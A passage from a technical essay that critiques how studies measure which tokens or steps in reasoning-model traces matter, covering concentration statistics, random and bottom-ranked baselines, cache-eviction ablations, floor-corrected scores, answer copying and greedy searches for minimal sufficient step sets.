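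Nobody has shown that twice the attention means twice the influence on the answer. If it did, there would be a reason to prefer one of these scales. Entropy has a similar problem, because it mixes uncertainty about the reasoning with uncertainty about the wording. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separated the choice of connecting words from the choice of what to say next. The connecting words accounted for up to 41% of the high-entropy set across 23 configurations.

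### Why accuracy can't be divided among tokens

Accuracy is measured for a whole set of kept tokens. Unlike wealth, it can't simply be added up, because the accuracy from keeping two sets together may not equal the sum of their separate accuracies.

In the trace about the binary digits of 66666, step 7 was enough to get the answer, and so were steps 2 and 9 together. If the model can't fill in gaps for itself, either set gives 100% accuracy, but all three steps together still give only 100%, and step 2 or step 9 alone adds nothing.

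A game theory method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 makes the credit add up. It adds the steps one at a time in every possible order and credits each with the average improvement it brings. Step 7 completes the answer unless steps 2 and 9 both come before it, which happens in a third of the orders, so it gets two-thirds of the credit. Steps 2 and 9 get a sixth each. Together they still produce the right answer every time with only a third of the credit, so even a fair division of credit doesn't predict how well a subset will do.

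Accuracy is also usually above zero even without a trace. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly without a trace, 60% with the full trace, and 57% with a fifth of its tokens. That fifth preserves 95% of the accuracy but only 85% of the improvement from the trace. Neither percentage measures the share of the accuracy that comes from those tokens.

A Lorenz curve shows shares of a total, so if the top 30% of tokens hold 95% of the total score, the other 70% must hold 5%. A plot of accuracy against the keep fraction doesn't allow this subtraction. The difference is easy to forget because the plot can resemble an upside-down Lorenz curve, with a steep rise followed by a plateau.

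### Pooled tokens and single traces

The entropy figures from Wang and colleagues and from Guan and colleagues pool tokens from many responses, which can produce a concentration that no single response has. For example, suppose four responses have an entropy of 0.1 at every token, and a fifth of the same length has 1.6 at every token. The top fifth of the pooled tokens then holds 1.6 / (1.6 + 4 × 0.1) = 80% of the entropy, even though entropy is uniform within each response.

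Real responses aren't that uniform, but their overall entropy levels do differ. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues examined 1,024 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to mathematics problems. They found that average entropy varied substantially between problems, and even between responses to the same problem. If a single entropy threshold is set at the 80th percentile of the pooled tokens, only 4.34% of the tokens in low-entropy responses might count as high-entropy.

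In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ranked training examples by the summed entropy of each example's most uncertain tokens, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the top fifth. The model averaged 31.3% on seven sets of competition problems when they took the most uncertain 0.5% of tokens within each example, and 28.5% when they applied one fixed entropy threshold to every example. They attribute the gap to differences in the scale of entropy between examples.

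Calculating the shares within each trace avoids the pooling problem, but averaging those shares can still mislead. If the top fifth of scores makes up 100% of the total in half the traces and 20% in the other half, the average is 60%, which describes none of them. Guo and colleagues plot the scores for twelve sample traces, one per benchmark for each model, but don't summarize how concentrated the scores are across all their traces.

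### What a paper should report

The best example to follow so far is *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026). Shen, Sheng and colleagues scored each token by how strongly a small base model and a larger reasoning model disagreed about it. They drew a Lorenz curve for every response and calculated its *Gini coefficient*, twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. The coefficient is 0 when all tokens score the same and close to 1 when one token has the entire total score. They averaged the coefficients within each of six mathematics benchmarks and then across the benchmarks, and got 0.936.

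The Gini coefficient of about 0.94 is far higher than the 0.76 of an 80/20 Pareto distribution. A response would have the same coefficient if 6.4% of its tokens shared all the disagreement equally. Shen and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the share of token choices handed to the reasoning model, so readers can see how concentrated the score is separately from its practical effect.

Curves with different shapes can have the same Gini coefficient, because it reduces the whole curve to one number. A claim about an 80/20 rule would be clearer if it gave the share of the total score held by the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of tokens in each trace. A paper could then report the median of each share and the range covering the middle half of the traces, alongside the accuracy when the same fractions of tokens are kept.

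With attention scores, the size of the total also matters, because a large share of a small total may not mean much. In the five-token example, only 70% and 60% of the two answer tokens' attention went to the trace.

Guo and colleagues could produce most of this without running a model again. They already have the scores and accuracies, so they would only need to sort the scores and add them up.

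## What do the random and bottom-ranked baselines show?

If the top-ranked tokens in a retention test do better than random ones, the ranking carries information about which tokens help. If they do better than the bottom-ranked ones, the ranking runs in the right direction. Neither result shows that the discarded tokens were useless or how many tokens the model needed.

In the ten-step trace about 66666, steps 7, 8 and 10 were each enough alone to give the right answer, and so were steps 2 and 9 together. Suppose the model can't fill in gaps and none of the other steps help. If a test keeps two steps, 25 of the 45 possible pairs are enough, so a random pair gives the right answer 56% of the time. A ranking with steps 8 and 10 at the top succeeds every time, and if it puts steps 3 and 5 last, its bottom pair always fails. These scores of 100%, 56% and 0% don't prove that only the top fifth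 of the trace matters, because the eight discarded steps also give the right answer and a single step would have been enough.

A direct test of whether the discarded tokens are useless is to keep only those tokens. For a claim about the top 30%, that means keeping the bottom 70%, but Guo and colleagues kept at most the bottom 50%. Their test at 30% compares the top 30% with the bottom 30%, so neither subset includes the middle 40%. The two subsets make up the whole trace only at 50%.

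### Keeping no older tokens at all

In the experiments with DynTS, the trimmed cache, Guo and colleagues changed or removed each of the cache's three parts in turn (the question, the recent tokens and the selected older ones). The text test had no such comparison. They measured average accuracy on the six benchmarks, in per cent.

| Contents of the cache | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (full cache) | 61.6 | 65.5 |
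| Top-ranked older tokens (normal DynTS) | 61.9 | 65.3 |
| Random older tokens | 42.2 | 61.9 |
| Bottom-ranked older tokens | 39.8 | 57.6 |
| No older tokens | 59.6 | 63.5 |
| Top-ranked older tokens, but no recent ones | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| Top-ranked older tokens, but no question | 39.8 | 62.6 |

The Llama model scores 19.7 points higher with the top-ranked tokens than with random ones, and the Qwen model scores 3.4 points higher. The gains over keeping no older tokens at all are 2.3 and 1.8 points. Using only the random baseline would therefore greatly overestimate what the selection adds, at least for the Llama model.

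In the "no older tokens" condition, the cache still holds the question and the most recent tokens. It keeps 2,000 recent tokens on AIME, AMC and GPQA, and 1,000 (Llama) or 1,500 (Qwen) on the two easier benchmarks. It probably holds more than that most of the time. If the software waits for the cache to reach its usual limit of 5,000 entries before evicting anything, the model can attend to between the last 2,000 and the last 4,900 tokens.

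Many responses aren't much longer than that. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same Qwen model averaged 4,100 tokens per response on MATH-500. With a 3,000-entry limit and a 1,500-token recent window, a response of that length goes through a single eviction. On AIME25 the average was about 15,000 tokens, or four evictions at the larger limit. The choice of older tokens has more chance to matter there, and the largest gains from choosing well were on a similar competition, AIME24, where Llama gained 5.3 points and Qwen 4.7.

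Keeping the top-ranked older tokens probably helps slightly. It beat keeping no older tokens in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the exception being GPQA on the Qwen model. But Guo and colleagues used four of the six benchmarks to compare settings for the recent window and the keep fraction, which may have slightly favoured the full method.

The comparison also doesn't control for cache size, because removing the selected tokens leaves a smaller cache. A fairer baseline would replace them with the same number of additional recent tokens. If that closed the remaining gap, the importance scores would have no benefit over just keeping the question and the newest text.

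### Why did random tokens do worse than none?

Surprisingly, adding random tokens to the cache lowered the Llama model's score from 59.6% to 42.2%. Guo and colleagues conclude that redundant tokens are harmful, and that other eviction methods lose accuracy because they keep such tokens by mistake.

The full cache is a problem for this explanation because it contains every redundant token, and the model scores 61.6% with it. If the tokens were harmful in themselves, they should lower that score too.

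A competing explanation is that the gaps between the retained tokens cause the damage. Models are trained on continuous text, but a random selection can leave half a formula, a stray "so" and two digits of a longer number. The model may handle this badly because it wasn't trained on text like this, regardless of how useful the tokens were in their original context. Removing all the older tokens is less unusual, since the model then has the question followed by an unbroken stretch of recent text.

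The individual scores suggest another possibility, which is that the random and bottom-ranked variants lost the question. These are the Llama model's results, in per cent.

| Contents of the cache | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | GPQA | GK23EN | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No older tokens | 44.0 | 27.3 | 85.0 | 44.0 | 71.5 | 85.9 |
| Bottom-ranked older tokens | 20.6 | 15.3 | 59.0 | 37.3 | 47.3 | 59.5 |
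| Top-ranked older tokens, no question | 19.3 | 14.6 | 59.0 | 38.1 | 47.8 | 59.8 |
| Recent tokens only | 18.6 | 14.6 | 59.5 | 37.6 | 47.0 | 58.1 |

Keeping the bottom-ranked tokens gives scores within 1.3 points of those from evicting the question on every benchmark. The Qwen model fits this pattern too, since it loses only 2.7 points without the question and is also the model whose score barely drops when random tokens are kept.

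The random and bottom-ranked baselines could plausibly have evicted the question. DynTS protects the question by giving its tokens an infinitely high importance score. A bottom-ranked variant that reverses this order would evict the question first. A random variant that draws equally from all the older entries would lose 70% of the question at the first eviction and 91% by the second. This is only a guess from the numbers, because Guo and colleagues describe both variants as choosing among *thinking* tokens, which implies that the question stayed. Checking their public code should settle the matter. If the guess is right, most of the 19.7-point margin on the Llama model comes from keeping the question.

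Evicting cache entries at random can work well if the prompt is kept. In *Random Attention* (2026), each attention head keeps the prompt and drops other entries at random, without scoring their importance. With the cache cut to about a quarter of its full size, this method was comparable to the strongest scoring method across four reasoning models and six tasks in mathematics, science and programming. It was significantly better in 31 of 60 comparisons with other methods.

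Part of the reason may be that each head draws its random tokens separately. If each of eight heads in a layer keeps a random quarter of the tokens, the chance that a given token survives in at least one of them is $1 - 0.75^8$, or 90%, so the layer loses few tokens completely. A single random draw for the entire model is a much harsher test because it removes the same 75% of tokens from every head, as a random cut to the text does.

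*AbridgeKV* reports a less favourable result. Keeping 128 entries from each completed block of 512 lowered scores by 7 to 20 points compared with the full cache, whether the entries were chosen at random, by recency or by accumulated attention.

### Subtracting what the model can do without a trace

In the text version of the test, the condition that corresponds to keeping nothing is an empty trace. The accuracy there is the floor from which improvement should count. If $A_p$ is the accuracy with a fraction $p$ of the trace, $A_0$ the accuracy with none of it and $A_1$ the accuracy with all of it, a floor-corrected score is

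$$C_p = \frac{A_p - A_0}{A_1 - A_0}.$$

It is 0 if the kept tokens do only as well as an empty trace, 1 if they do as well as the full trace, and negative if they do worse than an empty trace.

Tan and colleagues measured accuracy at both ends of the range for the distilled Qwen model that Guo and colleagues used. The last column of the table below applies their figures to a hypothetical subset that keeps 95% of the full accuracy on each benchmark. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

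| Benchmark | No trace (%) | Full trace (%) | Corrected score of the subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 92.3 | 2 |
| MATH-500 | 78.0 | 93.0 | 69 |
| AIME25 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 85 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 19.2 | 47.5 | 92 |

On MATH-500, for instance, the subset scores 0.95 × 93.0 = 88.35%, so it recovers 10.35 of the 15 points that the trace adds. On GSM8K, it recovers almost nothing. Across the four benchmarks, "95% of full accuracy" can therefore mean anything from recovering almost none of the trace's gain to recovering most of it.

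Researchers usually create the floor by forcing the thinking section to be empty or by filling it with a stock sentence. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) fills it with a statement that the model has finished thinking. The model then writes its solution and answer as usual, so it can still reason there. In this condition, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 781 tokens on average for MATH-500.

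Larger models may ignore the instruction. With an empty trace, the 32-billion-parameter version in Tan and colleagues' tests wrote 3,550 tokens on MATH-500 and got 94.2% right, compared with 3,462 tokens and 94.0% with a normal trace. It evidently reasoned after the thinking section had closed. The corrected score is useless here because its denominator is slightly below zero. Limiting the length of the final answer would help, as long as the limit is the same in every condition.

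The corrected score is unstable when its denominator is small. Every AIME25 score in that study is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had only 15 problems. If so, the gap between 26.7% and 40.0% is two problems, and one more correct answer moves the corrected score by 50 percentage points. The GPQA floor is also questionable, because guessing among the four options should give 25%. A score of 19.2% suggests that some responses contained no usable answer.

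Research groups also get different floors for the same model. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports 80.6% on MATH500 without thinking for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 2.6 points above the earlier figure. With that floor and the same full-trace accuracy, the imaginary subset's corrected score falls from 69% to 63%. Researchers should therefore measure the floor in their own setup and publish the three accuracies as well as the ratio.

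The text test from Guo and colleagues has no such floor, because its smallest keep fraction is 2%. In a 12,000-token trace, that is 240 tokens, more than enough to contain the final answer. One more run with an empty trace would add a point at 0% and show how much of the plateau at 30% the model reaches without the trace.

### Older tests had the same problems

Researchers developed retention tests before reasoning models existed, to evaluate explanations of simpler systems, such as a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The explanation marks the words that supposedly mattered, and the test checks the program's output when it is run on only those words, or on the review without them.

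DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into a standard benchmark with two measures. If $m(x)$ is the program's confidence in its original label given the whole text $x$, and $r$ is the marked part, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r).$$

A good explanation has a low sufficiency value, because the marked words alone preserve the model's confidence, and a high comprehensiveness value, because confidence falls sharply without them. To evaluate a full ranking, DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The retention test on reasoning traces is a sufficiency test. Keeping the bottom 70% would be the matching comprehensiveness test.

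They also ran ten random rankings for reference, and attention weights didn't always do better than these. On film reviews, keeping only the words with the most attention lowered confidence by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.330 for random words. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the drop was 0.583 for attention and 0.487 for random words. Across the seven datasets, attention did better than random words on three, tied on one and did worse on three. These models used attention differently from today's language models, so the results don't carry over directly, but they are a reason to run the random baseline every time.

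The floor caused trouble early too. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, describe a program that looks for personal attacks in comments on Wikipedia. It answers "no attack" even when the input is empty. For one harmless comment, the human annotators had marked no words at all, and this empty explanation scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency. Carton and colleagues therefore rescaled the measure using the program's response to empty input. If all the values stay within the allowed range, their rescaled formula reduces to

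$$\frac{m(r) - m(\varnothing)}{m(x) - m(\varnothing)},$$

which is the floor-corrected score with confidence in place of accuracy. After this correction, the explanations for "no attack" turned out to be barely more informative than nothing.

The unnatural-input problem is harder to fix. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large it can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. An image classifier's accuracy on the standard ImageNet collection fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a flat colour. A new classifier trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed, and the original classifier failed because it had never seen pictures like that.

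They also built an artificial dataset with 16 input features, only four of them informative, and removed the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

Retraining also has limitations. The new model may rely on features that the original one ignored. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, so a removal test can make each one look unimportant. *NormLime* (2019) used the version closest to a retention test, dropping the lowest-ranked features and training a new model on the rest. For reasoning traces, that would mean training one copy of a model on traces cut to the top-ranked 30% and another on traces cut to a random 30%. If their accuracies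 were close, much of the original gap was due to the strangeness of the random text.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that if removing some words changes a trained model's output, the removal caused the change. They object to how the resulting importance scores are interpreted. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model was never trained on text with words removed, so its response to such text depends heavily on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights.

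As a remedy, they trained small text classifiers on the normal examples plus copies with most of the tokens removed at random. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on normal text and rose by up to 22.9 points on text with tokens removed.

Training the model on cut text also changed which subsets looked sufficient. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues searched through random subsets of words for the one that best preserved the model's confidence. This crude method usually beat a popular ranking method at finding sufficient words. The best subsets for the ordinary model lost no confidence, while the best for the model trained on cut text lost 15 points. Unnatural input can therefore make a subset look more sufficient than it is. The same could be true of a top-ranked 30%, and a random baseline alone can't rule that out.

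The method of removing tokens also affects the result. For one ordinary classifier, cutting words out of the text lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than leaving them in place and blocking attention to them. The retention test on traces cuts the text, while cache eviction is closer to blocking attention.

### Testing against many random subsets

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, combine several of these corrections in one procedure. They take the top-ranked 20% of a text's tokens, calculate a floor-corrected score, and do the same for 50 random subsets of equal size. The *win rate* is the share of random subsets that the chosen tokens beat. A p-value then gives the probability of doing at least this well if the ranking were no better than chance:

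$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random subsets that score at least as high}}{50 + 1}.$$

They repeat the test with two ways of removing tokens, either deleting them or replacing them with tokens from other texts in the collection so that the input keeps its length.

Their example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model classifies as positive with a confidence of 0.78. With empty input, the confidence is 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the corrected score is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79, and the two words beat 46 of the 50 random pairs (92%). If other tokens replace the removed words, the confidence is 0.61, the corrected score falls to 0.39, and the win rate falls to 68%.

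Even a 92% win rate on one text is modest evidence. With 50 random subsets, it means four did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 5/51, or 9.8%. The lowest possible p-value with this many subsets is 1/51, about 2%. The main results are more solid because they use 500 examples per dataset.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four tasks, such as judging the tone of a review or the topic of a news story. They ranked tokens in two ways, by attention and by how strongly the output responds to small changes in a token (its *gradient*). When tokens were deleted, the ranking usually did worse than random in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and ranking method. Fourteen of those 18 used gradients and four used attention. This mildly supports the score used in the trace experiments, since both studies combine attention over all layers and heads.

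The removal method sometimes changed the result for attention, though. In five of 28 cases, switching from deletion to replacement moved the win rate across the 55% line that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The largest change was for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6% on the sentence-pair task. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. Neither method is reliably harsher, so Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty.

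They also compared their verdicts with those of *ERASER*'s raw measures on reasoning steps from ten large models. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 comparisons, and the raw measure gave the more favourable one in 49 of those. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, removing the chosen steps gave an apparently excellent comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%, meaning that removing random steps usually did at least as much damage.

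The procedure would need some changes for reasoning traces. If the only outcome is whether the answer is right, ties are common and count against the ranking. Suppose a model answers correctly from the top-ranked tokens and from all 50 random subsets. The win rate is then 0% and the p-value is 1, even though the top-ranked tokens could not have scored higher. The share of correct answers over many rollouts would give a finer scale. The test would also have to exclude problems that the model solves without a trace, because they leave a denominator near zero.

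The result could also depend on whether a test removes tokens or steps. In a preliminary test on 50 school-level problems, Basu and Chakraborty measured a necessity score for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model of 0.13 when they removed tokens and 0.80 when they removed steps. We may therefore learn little about steps from a finding about tokens, even for the same model and problems.

### Fairer opponents for the top 30%

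A scattered random 30% is an easy opponent. If each token survives with a probability of 0.3, a given run of three tokens, such as a short equation, stays whole 2.7% of the time. A run of five survives 0.2% of the time. Top-ranked tokens could win just by sitting next to each other more often. Other subsets with the same number of tokens would be harder to beat:

- The last 30% of the trace is readable, and it usually covers the final calculation and the answer. If it does as well as the top-ranked tokens, the importance scores have found nothing that a rule about position would miss.
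- A few unbroken blocks from random places keep most phrases intact. The gap between scattered tokens and blocks would measure how much damage the fragmentation does.
- Random whole sentences go further, because every kept piece is grammatical. They suit the claim that certain steps matter, and researchers who prune whole steps already use random steps for comparison.
- Random tokens can match the top-ranked ones in position and word type. If the ranking keeps 40 numerals and 60 nouns from the last tenth of a trace, the baseline draws 40 numerals and 60 nouns from that tenth at random.

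The matched draw is the most demanding baseline for an attention score. High-scoring tokens tend to be nouns, verbs and other content words, so a rule that kept only such words might recover much of the accuracy without any attention weights. We would know that the score picks out particular words, rather than content words in general, only if its tokens outperformed the matched ones.

Each baseline should also use many draws per trace, since one random subset may include a crucial line that another misses. The extra runs take fairly little compute because the traces already exist and the model only has to write the final answers.

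## How few steps are enough once the answer cannot be copied?

Even against a fair baseline, a model can pass a retention test by copying the answer. If a researcher kept only the sentence "The answer is 42", the model would still answer 42, and the test would show that a tiny fraction of the trace was sufficient.

Most traces contain several lines from which the answer could be copied. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find every line that gives a candidate answer or a value one trivial step away from it. The two distilled models in the retention test averaged 2.5 to 4.6 such lines per trace, depending on the benchmark. Across eight models, 17% to 48% of the tokens came after the first candidate, and over 90% of the later candidates left the answer unchanged.

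The importance score in that test is based on attention from the answer, so it may well favour these lines, which contain the text the model is about to write. Guo and colleagues don't describe removing them. A random selection is less likely to keep a usable copy. Suppose the answer is three tokens long and appears four times. If a random 30% of the tokens are kept, the chance that a given copy survives intact is 0.3³ = 2.7%, and the chance that at least one of the four does is 1 − 0.973⁴ ≈ 10%. A ranking that puts the answer tokens at the top keeps all four. Some of the gap between top-ranked and random tokens could therefore come from copying, and the published results don't show how much.

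### How often does a model need to see the answer?

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, measured this by cutting each of a stronger model's traces into ten segments. A weaker model read the first segment, then the first two, and so on, and had to answer immediately each time.

On AIME problems, the four weaker models scored between 16% and 46% with their own reasoning. With a complete trace from a stronger model, they came close to that model's accuracy. But among the runs where the trace was correct and the weaker model answered correctly at some point, 94.5% of the first correct answers came at or after the segment where the answer appeared. The weaker models also improved at almost the same points in the trace despite their different abilities, which fits copying better than reasoning. The 94.5% may be slightly too high because Cheng and colleagues counted any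 standalone occurrence of the correct number in the trace as the answer, and a small integer can appear by coincidence.

Copying explains much less on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, 64.4% of the first correct answers came before the trace revealed the answer, presumably because the weaker models often knew or guessed it. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers are grids with many entries, 40.1% of the first correct answers came before the complete grid appeared. However, on average, 82.8% of the entries were already in the text when a model first got the whole grid right.

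The AIME result also reversed when the weaker models could keep reasoning before they answered. In that condition, 88.1% of the first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. The model in the retention test on thinking tokens can finish the reasoning itself too, so an experiment has to prevent both copying and further reasoning to find out which steps are enough.

### Taking out the giveaways

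Nikankin and colleagues come closest to doing this. They tested five small open models on problems from MATH-500 and from HARP, a collection of several thousand mathematics problems. The models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and OLMo-3-7B-Think from the Allen Institute for AI.

They use only traces that lead to a correct answer on problems the model usually fails without reasoning. The second condition rules out many misleading cases. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, the forced answer to about half of the multiple-choice questions was the same at every point in the trace, including before the first step.

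Next, they delete what they call *shortcut steps*. A step is a shortcut if it meets any of these criteria:

- The model gets the right answer from that step alone in at least four of five attempts.
- The step contains the right answer in the box that these models put around a final result.
- The step announces an answer, with wording such as "So the answer is −21".

They then check whether all the remaining steps together are still enough for an immediate answer, and drop the trace if they aren't. Of the 2,808 correct HARP traces from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, only 938 (a third) passed. About a third of the correct HARP traces from the other two DeepSeek models also passed, compared with 68% of those from GPT-OSS.

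The models may still have reached those answers partly by reasoning, because the filter is strict enough to remove reasoning steps as well as steps that state the answer. In the trace about the binary digits of 66666, it removes steps 8 and 10 because they state the answer. Step 7 only places the number between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, but the filter deletes it too if the model can get "19" from it.

Finally, Nikankin and colleagues cut each surviving trace at the *sufficient prefix*, the shortest opening stretch from which the model can already answer. The prefix averaged 34% to 64% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset. Discarding later checks and second solutions makes the search easier, but it also removes some of the alternative routes to the answer before the search begins.

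### What counts as a core

The search looks for a *core*, a small subset of the prefix that meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency. If $T$ is the subset, $a^*$ the correct answer and $a_1,\dots,a_5$ the answers from five sampled completions, then

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency}(T) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\,[a_k = a^*],$$

and it must be at least 0.8. The phrase that asks for the answer ends with an open box, so the model has to fill in the result straight away and can't work out missing steps in writing.

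The second condition, *attainability*, requires the subset to be plausible as the model's own text. It uses *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens to which the model gives probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

It is 1 if the model was certain of every token, and 10 if it gave each token a probability of one in ten. If $x$ is the problem, $o$ the full trace, and $\sigma a^*$ the answer phrase followed directly by the correct answer, then

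$$\mathrm{Attainability}(T) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(T \mid x) - \mathrm{PPL}(o \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(\sigma a^* \mid x) - \mathrm{PPL}(o \mid x)}.$$

The full trace scores 1 and the bare answer scores 0, so "The answer is 42" now fails even though the model could copy the answer from it. A subset must again score at least 0.8 to pass. For example, if the perplexity is 2 with the full trace and 22 with the bare answer, a subset passes with a perplexity of 6 or lower.

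On MATH-500, Nikankin and colleagues got almost the same cores with attainability thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.99 the cores grew, because the search had to keep extra steps to make the text read naturally. Below 0.6 the condition no longer excluded degenerate subsets.

### Deleting one step at a time

A prefix of 50 steps has about 10¹⁵ subsets, far too many to test, so Nikankin and colleagues use a *greedy* search. It deletes one step, checks whether the remaining steps still meet both conditions, and puts the step back if they don't. It stops when it can't delete any remaining step. The last step of the prefix always stays.

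They compare three ways of choosing which steps to try first.

The *activation-based* ranking measures how strongly each step influences later ones. For an earlier step $s_i$ and a later step $s_j$, the influence is

$$I(s_i, s_j) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \sum_{t \in s_j} P_t}{\partial E_{s_i}} \right\rVert_F,$$

where $P_t$ is the probability of token $t$ and $E_{s_i}$ holds the input vectors of the tokens in $s_i$. In words, it measures how much the probabilities in the later step would shift if the input from the earlier step changed slightly. The method starts from the last step of the prefix and works backwards, collecting the steps with the most influence on those it has already collected. It begins with a low cutoff and raises it until the collection passes both tests. Then the greedy search tries to delete the collected steps, beginning with the least influential.

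In the *token-based* version, a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, takes the problem and the steps as input, identifies the steps that don't contribute to the answer, and ranks the others by importance. The greedy search follows that ranking.

The *random* version skips the first stage and tries deleting each step in random order. It takes much longer because it has more deletions to test.

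The table shows the average size of the core as a percentage of the steps in the prefix.

| Dataset and ranking | GPT-OSS 20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, activation-based | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| HARP, random order | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP, language model as judge | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500, activation-based | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |
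| MATH-500, random order | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500, language model as judge | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

With the activation-based ranking, 18% to 31% of the steps were enough, compared with 22% to 33% in random order and 31% to 43% with the judge. Random order gave smaller cores for OLMo on HARP, although Nikankin and colleagues describe the activation-based method as consistently the best. That exception may be a reporting error, since another table in the paper lists OLMo's core on HARP as 20.1% instead of 26.3%.

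Surprisingly, the judge did worse than chance, possibly because it discards steps in the first stage that the search can't bring back. A line that restates several earlier results is ideal for a small core because it holds them all in one step, but a careful reader would call it redundant because it adds nothing to the logic.

### A quarter of what?

These percentages are shares of the prefix, so the cores make up a smaller share of the whole trace. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500, the average trace has 87 steps and the prefix covers 54% of them. Multiplying these averages by the core's 23% gives about 11 steps, or 12% of the trace. The same calculation for the other models and datasets gives between 7% and 19%.

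Such figures depend heavily on how wordy a trace is. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, ran a similar greedy search on much shorter traces written as numbered steps. The same DeepSeek model averaged 12.3 steps on MATH-500, and the search kept 7.3 of them, or 59%. That count is not far from 11, but the percentage is about five times as high. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because numbered steps can be longer than sentences, and Chowdhury and Manocha don't describe removing steps that state the answer. Still, a model that adds a page of rechecking to every solution will seem to need a smaller fraction of its reasoning, even if it needs as many steps as before.

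### Why does a random order do nearly as well?

The activation-based ranking beat the random order in nine of the ten comparisons, but only by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. The gap between top-ranked and random tokens in a retention test is far larger because that test's random baseline keeps a random subset without checking individual deletions. The greedy search randomizes only the order in which it tries deletions, and it tests each one before accepting it.

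An invented example shows how much the testing helps. A trace has 20 steps, and the model needs four particular ones and no others. Five steps chosen at random include all four in 16 of the 15,504 possible selections, or 0.1% of the time. A greedy search finds the four every time, whatever order it tries deletions in, because it restores each of them after trying to delete it.

Chowdhury and Manocha compared the two approaches. When they deleted 40% of the steps at random, models kept their original answer 57% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. With tested deletions, the figure was 84%. When they deleted half of the steps, the figures were 47% and 79%.

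A search that accepts only deletions that preserve the answer should score 100%, so the 84% and 79% need an explanation. The likeliest one is that answers vary between runs. The same kind of noise affects the search by Nikankin and colleagues, which judges each subset on five completions. A subset that gives the right answer only 60% of the time still gets four or five out of five with a probability of

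$$5 \times 0.6^4 \times 0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.34.$$

The search tests many subsets, retries failed deletions later, and never restores a deleted step. This gives it many chances to accept a deletion by luck, so some of the cores are probably a little too small. Retesting each finished core with fresh completions would show how many still pass.

### When two steps do the same job

The results show that a small sufficient set usually exists in the traces that pass the filters. They don't show that it is the only one. Suppose a problem asks for 19 × 29 + 17 × 23, and the model can add in its head but can't multiply. It writes:

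1. 19 × 29 = 551.
2. 17 × 23 = 391.
3. Check: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, which makes 391.

The answer is 942. The model needs step 1, and it needs either step 2 or step 3.

| Steps kept | Does the model reach 942? |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | No |
| 1 only | No |

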